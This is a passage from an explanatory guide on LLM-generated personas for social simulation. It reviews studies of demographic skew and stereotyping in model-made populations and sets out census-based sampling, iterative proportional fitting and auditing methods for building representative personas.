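| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none | 0 | male, 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.1% | Asian, 0.9% | 0.08 | male, 78% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | Asian, 0.6% | 0.10 | male, 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6% | Latino, 7.3% | 0.65 | female, 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0% | Asian, 34.8% | 1.12 | female, 88% |

Each trait needs its own audit, because a model can vary widely on one trait and collapse on another. GPT-4o made almost everyone White but was the most varied model on gender, with 29 per cent of its people non-binary. Claude had the most racial variety but made 99.9 per cent of its people agnostic. Llama 3.2 3B collapsed on three traits at once, making everyone White, male and heterosexual.

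The ten runs of each model were very similar. The standard deviation of the White share was below two percentage points for every model, so generating the population again would not have helped. The questionnaires came from a simulation of 826 students, of whom 655 were women with an average age of about 19. The new personas were around 30 on average, and all of Llama 3.2 3B's were men, so any traces of age and sex in the answers didn't reliably carry over.

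The researchers edited the questionnaire answers so that each person scored as high as possible on psychoticism, a six-question scale that includes items about taking drugs and preferring one's own way to the rules. The edited answers did not refer to race, but the share of people Claude labelled White fell from 62 to 6 per cent, and the share it labelled "Other" rose from 3 to 82 per cent. GPT-4o's White share fell only from 99 to 90 per cent, and Llama 3.2 3B still labelled everyone White. Raising neuroticism instead changed the racial labels much less.

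"Other" included every ambiguous label, so Claude's 82 per cent could reflect an unusual identity or a refusal to name one. Either way, a few answers about personality were enough to change the model's usual choice. Audit results from one kind of persona may not hold for another, even with the same model and output fields.

### Occupations and the race they bring with them

Van der Linden and colleagues used more than 1.5 million personas to calculate the top share and entropy within each of 41 occupations. The table gives the median top share across occupations.

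| Model | Median top share, race | Median top share, gender |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97% | 100% |
| Mistral-medium | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62% | 89% |

For three of the models, average racial entropy was between 0.62 and 0.83, compared with 1.31 in US labour statistics. Gemini's average was 1.26, close to the real figure, but it made 99.9 per cent of housekeepers and 96 per cent of cooks Hispanic. Its average would therefore have misled someone simulating kitchen staff, even if it was a reasonable guide for office workers.

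The dominant race also changed from job to job. The Asian share of biologists was 87 percentage points above the real share in Mistral's output, and the Asian share of librarians was 82 points too high in DeepSeek's. Across all four models, the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points too high. A researcher who checked only one of these occupations would have misjudged the model's default.

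Stereotypes don't explain every choice. In 27 of 164 combinations of occupation and model, the model reversed the real majority gender, and 20 of those reversals made women the majority. Women are 23 per cent of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85 per cent of software developers women, compared with 20 per cent in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute reversals like these to model developers' efforts to increase diversity. That is plausible for software developers, but less obviously so for chefs.

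### Separating a uniform shift from exaggeration

A model can have too few Black people everywhere, or it can put too many in some jobs and too few in others. These errors call for different corrections. Van der Linden and colleagues separated them by fitting a curve for each group across the occupations:

log(m / (1 − m)) = α + β · (b − b_med)

Here m is the group's share among the model's personas in an occupation, b is its real share, and b_med is the median of the real shares. In an occupation where b equals b_med, the last term is zero, so α alone determines the model's share. The shift is that share minus b_med. For women in the pooled data, b_med is 36 per cent and α is −0.85, which corresponds to a model share of about 30 per cent, so the shift is −6 points.

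β measures how quickly a group's share in the model's output rises as its real share rises. The researchers rescaled β so that zero means the two shares rise in step, a positive value means the model exaggerates differences between occupations, and −1 means the model's share stays the same whatever the real share is.

| Model | Black: shift (points) | Black: slope | Asian: shift (points) | Asian: slope |
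|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −10.9 | −0.85 | −2.8 | +2.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −10.8 | −0.90 | +12.6 | +1.05 |
| Mistral-medium | −11.1 | −1.00 | −4.1 | +2.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −10.6 | −1.00 | −3.7 | +2.80 |

Black workers are nearly absent from the typical occupation in all four models, and their share barely rises in occupations where more of them work in reality. The Asian share is 12 points too high on average across all occupations and models, but only Gemini puts too many Asian people in the typical occupation. The other three models put slightly too few there, and their surplus comes from a few jobs in which they make almost everyone Asian.

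Pooling the models can even reverse a result. The pooled estimate for women was −6 points, although three of the four models shifted by +7 to +11. The averages for health records in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* also hide differences between models. On average, the seven models were within about one point of the correct share of Black patients, but Yi-6B was 17 points too low and Yi-34B was 15 points too high. The error was consistent only for Hispanic patients, whose share was 9 to 14 points too low in every model.

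The occupation study's comparison with US labour statistics can overstate how much the models underrepresent White workers. The statistics count Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a White Hispanic worker appears in both categories, and the shares for cooks, for example, add up to about 133 per cent. The models gave fewer than 1 per cent of their people more than one label. If a model labels a White Hispanic cook only as "Hispanic", a White worker appears to be missing even though the model has made no mistake.

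This mismatch must account for some of the average 31-point shortfall in White workers, and possibly a large part of it. The finding about housekeepers is more reliable, because the overlap doesn't change the Hispanic share in the statistics. A researcher can avoid the problem by using a benchmark with mutually exclusive categories, such as "Hispanic" and "White, not Hispanic". The chi-square test also requires such categories.

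### Medical cases in which the default is not White

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares model-generated patients with the people who actually have each disease. The researchers asked two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to describe US patients with 18 medical conditions. They ran ten versions of the prompt 100 times each for every condition and model, which produced 1,000 patients per condition and model, or 36,000 altogether. The main text doesn't report a temperature.

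Both models produced too many Black patients and too few White patients. For the median disease, OpenAI's o3-mini made the Black share 44 percentage points too high and the White share 8 points too low. For DeepSeek-R1, the errors were 31 and 21 points. The errors varied widely between diseases. For o3-mini, the White share ranged from 56 points too low to 33 points too high.

The racial mix differed significantly from the benchmark for all 18 conditions in both models, even after a correction for the number of tests. With 1,000 patients per condition, fairly small errors would also have been significant, so Docking and colleagues set a second threshold, an error of 20 percentage points for at least one race. By that measure, o3-mini failed on 14 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 on 16. An earlier study of GPT-4 found 12 failures. The researchers used that study's published figures instead of rerunning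 GPT-4, so the comparison can't establish that reasoning makes the problem worse.

The models' written reasoning suggests a possible cause. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1 justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without using any figures. This confuses a higher risk with a majority of patients. Suppose Black people are 13 per cent of a population and have twice everyone else's risk of a disease. They would make up about 23 per cent of patients, but a model that always picks the group with the highest risk would make all the patients Black.

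Context can determine gender just as strongly. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, all 40 simulated plastic-surgery patients were women, although the prompts didn't specify gender. When GPT-3.5 simulated general patients for Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 65 per cent were men, but 91 per cent of the people it simulated in the personality study were women.

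### Telling the model the right proportions

An obvious response to a bad audit result is to put the census figures in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried this with six models, asking each to describe a person in a coat for use in generating images. The prompt stated the target shares for gender and race, and each model answered it in 1,000 independent calls at temperature 1. These are the results for four of the models.

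| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 57.5% | 20.0% | 12.6% | 6.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 0% | 24.7% | 33.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.5% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 28.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 27.1% | 10.6% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.3% | 42.9% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 97.2% |

Every model missed the targets by a statistically significant margin. GPT-4o produced no Hispanic people, while Llama 4 Scout produced more than twice as many as requested. The total variation distance from the target racial mix was 39 points for GPT-4o but only 7 for Qwen. Qwen's racial mix would be usable for some purposes if its gender balance were not so far off.

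The instruction did have an effect. GPT-4o made 99 per cent of people White in the personality study and 42 per cent here, though the two tasks differ in more than the stated proportions. But independent calls can't balance one another, even when the prompt states the target. A prompt that states the right proportions needs its own audit because it may replace one skew with another.

### When the output contains no race

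If a persona only answers opinion questions, there are no labels to count. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) instead measured how close in meaning the answers from personas with stated identities were to answers from prompts that stated none. The identity whose answers are closest to those given without one may be the model's default.

In the main comparison, answers to prompts that named no identity were closest to those of able-bodied personas in all five models, middle-aged personas in four and White personas in three. Three of five is fairly weak evidence of a White default. The method also can't establish that a model represents a particular person when the prompt names no identity, because adding "White" to a prompt may change the wording of an answer less than adding another race does. A builder who needs to know the race behind an answer has to specify it in the prompt.

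## Deciding who is in the population before the model is called

The most direct way to prevent demographic collapse is to stop asking the model to choose anyone's race. The researcher draws race and the other important attributes from population data with an ordinary random-number generator, then writes them into each persona. The model only has to answer the survey questions. Silicon sampling originally worked this way.

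Drawing one attribute takes a few lines of code. In the example census, a random number from 0 to 0.60 stands for White, 0.60 to 0.79 for Hispanic, 0.79 to 0.92 for Black and 0.92 to 1 for Asian, so a draw of 0.83 makes the next persona Black. A thousand draws give about 80 Asian personas, usually between 63 and 97. A researcher who wants to remove that variation can fix the counts at 600, 190, 130 and 80 and shuffle the list. With either method, temperature doesn't affect the racial mix, so a low setting can't make a group disappear, though it can still narrow the range of answers.

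### Census shares or equal quotas

Census shares work well when a study estimates one figure for a whole population, but they leave few personas in the smaller groups. With 80 Asian personas, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of 5.6 points. Equal quotas of 250 per group reduce that to 3.2 points, so they work better for comparing groups. Both standard errors assume that answers vary like independent draws, and response collapse can undermine that assumption.

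Equal quotas distort the overall result unless the researcher weights the groups. Suppose 40 per cent of White personas, 50 per cent of Hispanic personas, 70 per cent of Black personas and 60 per cent of Asian personas agree with a statement. The unweighted average is 55 per cent, but weighting each group by its census share gives 47 per cent.

Each group's share should come from the population under study, which may not be all adults. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used personas of Twitter users, so it multiplied each age group's census share by the proportion of that group who use Twitter and rescaled the results. People aged 65 and over make up about 23 per cent of the adults in its census figures but 14 per cent of its personas.

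A simulation can also query the model equally often for every kind of person and apply the population shares afterwards. In *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined two age bands, four races, two genders, three education levels and two income bands to make 96 profiles. They asked models at least five times whether each profile would report flu symptoms. Each simulated resident, drawn from local census data, then received a stored answer for their own profile. Some of the 96 profiles may not exist in the population, but this does no harm because their answers are never used.

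### Why one-way shares produce the wrong people

A researcher who has census shares for several attributes may draw each one separately. This gives the right totals for each attribute but usually the wrong number of people with each combination of attributes. The table shows 1,000 invented adults and the numbers that independent draws would give on average.

| | Real: widowed | Real: not widowed | Independent draws: widowed | Independent draws: not widowed |
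|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 1 | 299 | 18 | 282 |
| 35 to 64 | 14 | 486 | 30 | 470 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 155 | 12 | 188 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 60 | 940 |

Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by 1,000. Under-35s are 30 per cent of the population, so independent draws give them 30 per cent of the widowed people, or 18 instead of 1, and leave out most of the older widows and widowers.

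The Twitter study drew each persona's race from national shares, independently of city and age. In a large enough sample, Detroit and El Paso would therefore have the same racial mix, and so would every age group, although older Americans are more often White than younger ones.

Drawing each demographic attribute independently is the right choice for an experiment on the model itself. If race is unrelated to age, income and city, any difference between the racial groups' average answers must come from the race label or chance. But a simulated population is supposed to reproduce the differences between real groups, and part of those differences comes from how the groups differ in age, income and location.

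NVIDIA's million Korean personas closely matched official figures for age, sex and province, but not for some combinations of traits. Their documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently of one another. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared combinations of the personas' traits with official Korean statistics. Among the personas, women's share of male-dominated occupations was two to three times the real figure. Engineering graduates were one percentage point more likely than humanities graduates to operate plant and machinery, compared with about 15 points among real graduates. Military service barely varied with age, although conscription concentrates it among young men.

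Bae measured the strength of each association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two attributes are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. For sex and occupation, V was 0.21 in the personas and 0.36 in the official data. Bae flagged any pair whose V in the personas was below 70 per cent of the official value, though whether sex and occupation are flagged depends on how one sorts free-text job titles into official categories. The gap was larger for field of study and occupation, with a V of 0.08 in the personas and 0.24 in the official data. Researchers can run the same check on any pair of attributes that has a real cross-tabulation.

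### Drawing whole people

The simplest way to get the combinations of traits right is to draw complete records of real people. The US Census Bureau publishes anonymised individual records from its American Community Survey, called the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS). Each record contains one person's age, sex, race, education, income, occupation and other details, along with a weight, which is roughly the number of people the record represents. The researcher draws records in proportion to their weights and turns each into a persona. A record of a 45-year-old Hispanic electrician who rents becomes a persona with all four of those traits.

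Checking the drawn sample against its source is still worthwhile. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) compared 1,000 sampled personas with the 100,000 adults they came from. Women were 52.8 per cent of the sample and 51.1 per cent of the source, and the largest gap in the education categories was 2.3 points, for people with graduate degrees. Gaps of about that size are normal in a sample of 1,000.

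Researchers can also fill quotas with whole records. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) first drew a pool of adults from PUMS in proportion to their weights. It then built its set of personas one at a time, adding whichever record brought the counts on 24 attributes closest to an even split. The personas keep real combinations of attributes, and rare categories get more personas than they would in a proportional sample. However, people who are unusual in several ways become much too common, so overall percentages from such a set don't describe the country.

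PUMS identifies only fairly large areas, which is a problem for a study of one town, and it doesn't record political party, religion or opinions. A study of politics can instead draw respondents from a political survey, as Argyle and colleagues did, so that each respondent's party and demographic details come from the same record.

### Iterative proportional fitting, step by step

Sometimes a researcher knows how many people in a town have each trait but not how many have each combination of traits. Iterative proportional fitting takes the combinations from a larger area and adjusts their counts until they match the town's totals.

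Suppose a regional sample of 100 people contains 20 Hispanic renters, 10 Hispanic owners, 20 other renters and 50 other owners. The town has 1,000 adults, of whom 400 are Hispanic and 600 are not, and 500 rent and 500 own. The researcher scales the table to match the ethnicity totals, then the housing totals, and repeats. Each adjustment uses the same rule:

new count = old count × (target total / current total)

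There are 30 Hispanic people in the sample and 400 in the town, so the first step multiplies both Hispanic counts by 400/30 and the other two counts by 600/70. The ethnicity totals are then right, but there are 438 renters instead of 500. The second step multiplies both renter counts by 500/438 and both owner counts by 500/562. This makes the ethnicity totals slightly wrong again, and the next round corrects them.

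| Step | Hispanic renters | Hispanic owners | Other renters | Other owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional sample | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Match ethnicity | 267 | 133 | 171 | 429 |
| Match housing | 304 | 119 | 196 | 381 |
| Match ethnicity | 288 | 112 | 203 | 397 |
| Match housing | 293 | 110 | 207 | 390 |
| After many rounds | 291 | 109 | 209 | 391 |

In the final table, 73 per cent of Hispanic adults rent, compared with 35 per cent of everyone else. Independent draws from the town's totals would have given 50 per cent for both groups. The method keeps the odds ratio of the original sample, which is (20 × 50) / (10 × 20) = 5. Multiplying a whole row or column by one number multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same number, so no step changes the ratio.

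The accuracy of the fitted table depends on the starting sample. If housing and ethnicity are less closely related in the town than in the region, the table will overstate the link, and the error can't be detected from the totals. A combination with a count of zero in the sample also stays at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A small sample can therefore exclude a rare group of people who do live in the town.

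*GenWorld* (2026), a city simulation, uses this procedure to combine age and gender in each census tract, then draws residents from the fitted table. With more attributes, adjusting the weights of whole records is easier. *EPICAST 2.0* (Alexander, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes a disease model that contains no language model. It uses a related method to create a population of about 324 million people, copying PUMS records in numbers that match the totals of each small neighbourhood, which preserves the links between race, income and occupation.

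The fitting can also fail if there are too few suitable candidates. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) checked that each target category had enough candidates to fill its places, a sensible precaution for small groups. It generated 100,000 candidate profiles, kept 96,538 after validation and ran 500 rounds of fitting before drawing 1,000. The worst-fitting distribution was still about 0.8 percentage points from its target in total variation distance.

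Correct demographics don't guarantee realistic answers. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) compared iterative proportional fitting with a method that selects personas by how closely their answers to a personality questionnaire match real people's. The second method reproduced the distribution of human personality scores better, though the comparison favours it because it was designed to match such answers. The result still shows that two populations with the same demographics can differ in personality.

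### Why stating the shares in the prompt is not enough

Putting the census shares in the prompt fails because a model can be given the right shares and still not sample from them. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, its answer switched to B, so the instruction affected which answer it gave but not how often it gave it.

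In Zhao and colleagues' census task, GPT-4o produced no Hispanic people, even though the worked example in the prompt was a Hispanic woman. The example may have influenced Llama 4 Scout, which made too many people Hispanic and female, but it can't explain GPT-4o's result.

Caution about race doesn't explain the failures either. The same prompt asked for seven coat colours in equal numbers, and Llama 3.3 made 96 per cent of the coats green. Heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but no model produced one as high as 6.

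That task asked for gender, race, height and coat colour together, so the number of instructions may have made it harder for the models. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues report a test of race alone on five models, which did not include GPT-4o. The distances below are total variation distances from the target mix, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | White, race alone | Hispanic, race alone | Distance, race alone | Distance, four attributes |
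|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 57.5% | 20.0% | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 13.4% | 13.6 points | 25.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.5% | 26.1% | 20.1 points | 7.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.3% | 14.0% | 20.4 points | 22.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93.6% | 6.0% | 36.1 points | 22.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.5% | 0% | 38.0 points | 23.5 points |

Simplifying the task helped GPT-OSS considerably and DeepSeek slightly, but made the other three models perform worse. Qwen's good result in the longer task therefore looks more like luck than an ability to follow the census. Researchers can't assume that a prompt that works will still work when shortened.

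Changing the decoding settings didn't fix the problem. Zhao and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 with GPT-4o and Gemma 3. They also varied top-p, which limits the draw to the most probable words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. In separate calls at the altered settings, Gemma 3 passed no statistical tests and GPT-4o passed only one, on one of the study's 15 distributions at a temperature of 1.2. For a yes-or-no draw with a 70 per cent target, GPT-4o missed by about 31 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and 21 at 1.2. These tests used numbers, so they don't show how much the settings would change a racial mix.

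Asking for everyone in one response can also produce the wrong combinations of attributes, even when one attribute looks right. Zhao and colleagues asked three models for pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.5. When the models wrote all the pairs in one response, the second number always passed when tested on its own, but it always had the wrong distribution among pairs whose first number was above zero.

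Newer models have the same problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini models to pick one of four servers with equal probability, in 1,024 separate calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked server C 70 per cent of the time and server D 0.1 per cent of the time. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) repeated the census task with Qwen3.5-9B, which made 48 per cent of people Hispanic.

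Guo and colleagues then had the model create its own randomness. It wrote two random-looking strings, compared them character by character to produce a series of ones and zeros, and converted the result into a category. The share of women fell from 78 to 48 per cent, close to the target of 50.5. The Hispanic share fell to 30 per cent, which is still about 1.5 times its target. The method removes most of the error but adds many steps to each call, while a random-number generator can sample from the target distribution exactly.

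Models sample much more accurately when the random number comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, and all but the smallest Qwen3 models converted such numbers into categories accurately enough to pass a statistical test. Letting the model run code can fail. When Gemini models wrote and ran a short sampling program in every call, the results became almost deterministic, probably because each call started a fresh environment with the same random seed. Drawing all 1,000 people in a single run of one program avoids this, even with a fixed seed, because the generator advances after each draw.

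### What happens when the model writes the rest

Supplying a few attributes and letting the model add the others seems a reasonable compromise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested it with about a million personas from six open models. They started with 1,000 people per US state, drawn from census data on the combinations of age, sex, race and state, and compared four versions of them:

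| Persona type | What the model added |
|---|---|
| Meta | nothing |
| Objective tabular | measurable facts such as education, occupation and income, mostly from fixed lists |
| Subjective tabular | the same facts, plus personality, lifestyle, religion, ideology and party |
| Descriptive | a free-form portrait |

Models then voted as these personas in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the census-only personas came closest to the real results. The votes moved further towards the Democrats as the model wrote more, and with the descriptive personas the Democrats won every state in 2024. The shift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training.

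Li and colleagues also had each model answer for personas written by the other models, and concluded that the problem wasn't specific to one model. The direction of the error can vary, though. Yi-34B, which they treat as an exception, leaned strongly to the right.

Personas with more model-written detail also more often preferred an environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so the shifts aren't necessarily errors, but they show that the choice of persona type can change the result of a market study. On 500 questions from Pew surveys, where human answers were available, the persona type affected accuracy more on some topics than on others.

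One possible cause is the tone of the descriptions. Automated sentiment analysis found that the text became more positive and more subjective as the model added detail. Words such as "proud", "family" and "community" were common in the descriptive personas, and signs of hardship were rare. A simpler possible cause for the subjective tabular personas is that the model chose each person's party and ideology, and may have created too many Democrats, which would skew the vote toward Democratic candidates. Counting the personas in each party before the simulated vote would test this.

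The voting prompt may have exaggerated the shift. It told the model to choose at random among possible answers according to their probability, which models do badly. If extra detail moves a persona from slightly Republican to slightly Democratic, a model that always gives the more probable answer will switch the persona's vote, even though the probabilities changed only a little.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of model-written detail from the effect of detail in general. None of the four persona types adds a comparable amount of information from real people, so longer personas might have caused some of the shift regardless of who wrote them. Even so, the results are a good reason not to let a model add detail just to make personas look realistic. Li and colleagues argue that census data often lack the combinations of attributes needed for richer personas. That is true of published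 tables, but individual PUMS records already contain most of the facts in their objective type, including education, income and occupation.

### What to supply and what to leave open

The researcher should supply every attribute that the analysis will use to form groups, and every attribute likely to affect the answers. For most surveys of US adults, that leads to something like this:

| Attribute | What to do | Where to get it |
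|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, place | supply | census or survey record |
| Education, income, occupation, household | supply | the same record |
| Party, ideology, religion | supply if the questions touch on them | survey record |
| Name | supply or omit | name statistics by ethnicity and birth year |
| Hobbies, habits, life story | omit unless the task needs them | real interviews, or the model with an audit |

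Names need care because they carry information about race and age. If the model chooses them, it can reuse a handful of names across a whole population, as GPT-4 did with its UK patients, or give someone a name that fits badly with the supplied race.

Leaving an attribute out of the persona is usually safer than asking the model to fill it in. The model's associations may still affect the answer if the attribute is missing, but any value the model fills in becomes a fact of the persona that shapes every later answer. If the task needs a life story, the researcher should fix the other attributes before the model writes it, then audit the details the model added just as they would audit a race it had filled in.

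### Checking that the model kept what it was given

Each persona should have an identification number that links its answers to the original record. The analysis can then take race from that record and ignore any race the model gives in its output. This matters most when the model rewrites the persona. For example, the tabular templates used by Li and colleagues asked the model to enter age, sex, race and state again, so it could change them.

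If the output is a form, a program can compare its fields with the record. For a free-form biography, a person or a separate model call must first infer race, age and other attributes from the text alone. The researcher then compares these with the record. Some biographies won't mention race, so "not stated" should be a separate category from "wrong".

The error rate should be broken down by group. If the model changes the race of 10 personas out of 1,000, the overall error is 1 per cent. If all 10 were among the 80 Asian personas, the error for that group is 12.5 per cent.

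When a persona fails the check, the researcher should run the same record again instead of drawing a new person. Suppose the model fails on one in eight Asian personas and on nobody else. If the researcher replaced each failed persona with a new draw from the census, the replacement would usually come from another group, and the Asian share would fall from 8 to about 7 per cent even though every draw was correct.

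## Describing identity without flattening the group

Drawing race from a census record gives a simulated population the right number of Black, Hispanic and Asian people. The people within each group can still sound alike, and they can sound like an outsider's idea of the group. How much this happens depends partly on how the persona conveys race. Researchers mostly use one of four formats:

| Format | Example |
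|---|---|
| Explicit label | "You are a Hispanic woman." |
| Name | "You are Ms. Garcia." |
| Interview | An interviewer asks about race and gender, and the person answers "Hispanic" and "female" |
| Longer biography | "You are a 52-year-old Hispanic woman. You work as a nurse, rent a flat in Tucson and look after your father." |

### Text about a group and text by its members

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson give two reasons to expect trouble from explicit labels. One is that web text rarely records its author's race, so a model learns what "Asian person" means mostly from passages that use the phrase, and outsiders write many of those. When a persona contains the label, the model may imitate text about the group instead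 of text by its members, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal.

Their other argument concerns flattening, the loss of differences within a group. They attribute it to cross-entropy, the quantity that training on text minimises, because it rewards a model for producing likely text. This argument is weaker. Suppose p_k is the share of a group's texts that give answer k, and q_k is the model's probability for that answer. Then

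cross-entropy = −Σ_k p_k · log q_k

This is lowest when every q_k equals p_k. If 70 per cent of the texts give one answer and 30 per cent give another, a model with the same probabilities scores 0.61 (using natural logarithms), while a model that puts 99 per cent on the common answer scores 1.39. Learning to predict text should therefore preserve minority answers. Later training and low temperatures are better explanations for why those answers disappear, and all four models in the experiment had gone through some fine-tuning.

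Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers collected 100 answers per question and identity from each model and measured whether these were more like the members' answers or the imagined ones. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all from 2023, so the exact figures are out of date.

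When asked what it is like to belong to a group, models playing White personas gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The same was true in 18 comparisons for personas with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary personas. Black and Asian personas showed no consistent pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. The effect mostly disappeared for White personas on political questions, but it remained for non-binary personas and personas with impaired vision. For example, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it described views "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me".

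Flattening was much more widespread. For nearly every identity, all four models gave less varied answers than the corresponding human group did, on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. The models' non-binary personas, for example, often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while one human participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they".

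Raising the temperature didn't solve this. GPT-4 wrote nonsense at 1.4, the highest of the three temperatures tested (1.0, 1.2 and 1.4). It exceeded human variety only at that setting and only on one measure, the number of distinct words and word pairs, which nonsense inflates. The three other measures stayed below the human level.

Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants, though not for Black men simulated with Llama 2. Names helped White personas less. The test used only two names per group, too few to separate the effect of race from whatever else the model associates with a particular name.

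Builders may not need to specify race if they only want a wide range of ideas, such as ways an app might cause harm, and aren't trying to represent any group. In three tasks of this kind, short invented biographies about pets and favourite meals usually produced more distinct answers than demographic labels did.

### What the interview format changes

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* separates how to convey race from how to ask the model to take the role, two choices that the four formats combine. The researchers conveyed race with a name, a label, or a form-like phrase such as "a person of race 'Hispanic'". They asked the model to take the role by addressing it directly ("You are…"), describing the person in the third person ("Think of…"), or using an interview. They tested all nine combinations on five open models.

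In one task, models described themselves as personas from 15 groups. Prompts that used names or interviews produced fewer marked words than direct labels in every model, and they reduced the differences between groups in the number of marked words. They also lowered the share of Black personas who wrote about "resilience" or "strength", and of non-White personas who wrote about "heritage" or "culture". Self-descriptions usually became more varied too, though not consistently for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

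Direct labels could also change the language of the response. Although the prompts were in English, OLMo 2 32B wrote 72 per cent of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language when the prompt addressed it directly with a label, and none when the same label appeared in an interview. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose slightly, from 8 per cent with the direct label to 13 per cent in the interview, so the interview format does not reliably prevent the switch in every model.

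A separate task compared the models' answers to 100 Pew survey questions with those of eight real groups. The measure was Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. Lower is better, and random answers scored 0.25. These are the averages for OLMo 2 7B, the model that matched people best:

| How race is conveyed | Direct | Third person | Interview |
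|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Label | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Form-like phrase | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The interview helped when it stated race outright, but names made no visible difference to the opinions. The paper recommends both, but this model's results support using only the interview for surveys. Names seem more useful for free text, where stereotyped language is the main worry.

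The match also varied by group. Averaged over all nine formats, the distance was 0.12 for Black women and men, 0.13 for Hispanic women and men, 0.14 for Asian women, 0.13 for Asian men, 0.15 for White women, and 0.16 for White men. White opinions were the hardest to match, even though White personas' self-descriptions contained relatively few marked words. A format that sounds less stereotyped for a group doesn't necessarily represent its opinions better.

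Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers on average. In 88 per cent of cases, Llama put more than 99.9 per cent of its probability on one option. It was good at identifying each group's majority opinion but gave almost no probability to the group's other opinions, and a change of wording is unlikely to fix this.

### When every answer is about race

Explicit labels can lead models to write about race in answers to questions that have little to do with it. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people in the United States six questions about themselves, on topics including their average day, skills and hopes. They then gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 the same questions with matching personas, at a temperature of 1.0. The shortest personas gave only race, and the fullest added age, gender, occupation, nationality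 and relationship status.

People of every race wrote mostly about work, family and everyday life. The models' Hispanic personas wrote about "abuela" and "salsa", their Asian personas about "immigrant" parents and "kimchi", and their Black personas about "Atlanta", "jazz" and "resilience". Racial language remained prominent even when the personas were most detailed. Some of this language repeats words from the prompts, such as "Black" and "Asian", but repetition doesn't explain words such as "kimchi".

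The comparison isn't quite even, because the survey introduction asked people how they express their identities and did not mention race, while every model's prompt did. But prompts in real simulations also mention race, and a model can respond as if the label were a request to talk about race when the researcher meant it as background.

The problem is easy to miss because the personas' answers have a positive tone, and a reviewer who looks only for insults will miss it. On a scale from −1 to 1, one automated measure of tone rated the Hispanic personas' answers at 0.81 and Hispanic participants' answers at 0.48. *Marked Personas* (2023), which introduced the marked-words method, had already found that generated personas contained more stereotyped words than people's own descriptions, but that these words all seemed positive.

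Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how much the texts within each group differed in meaning. These are the scores when the persona gave only race:

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

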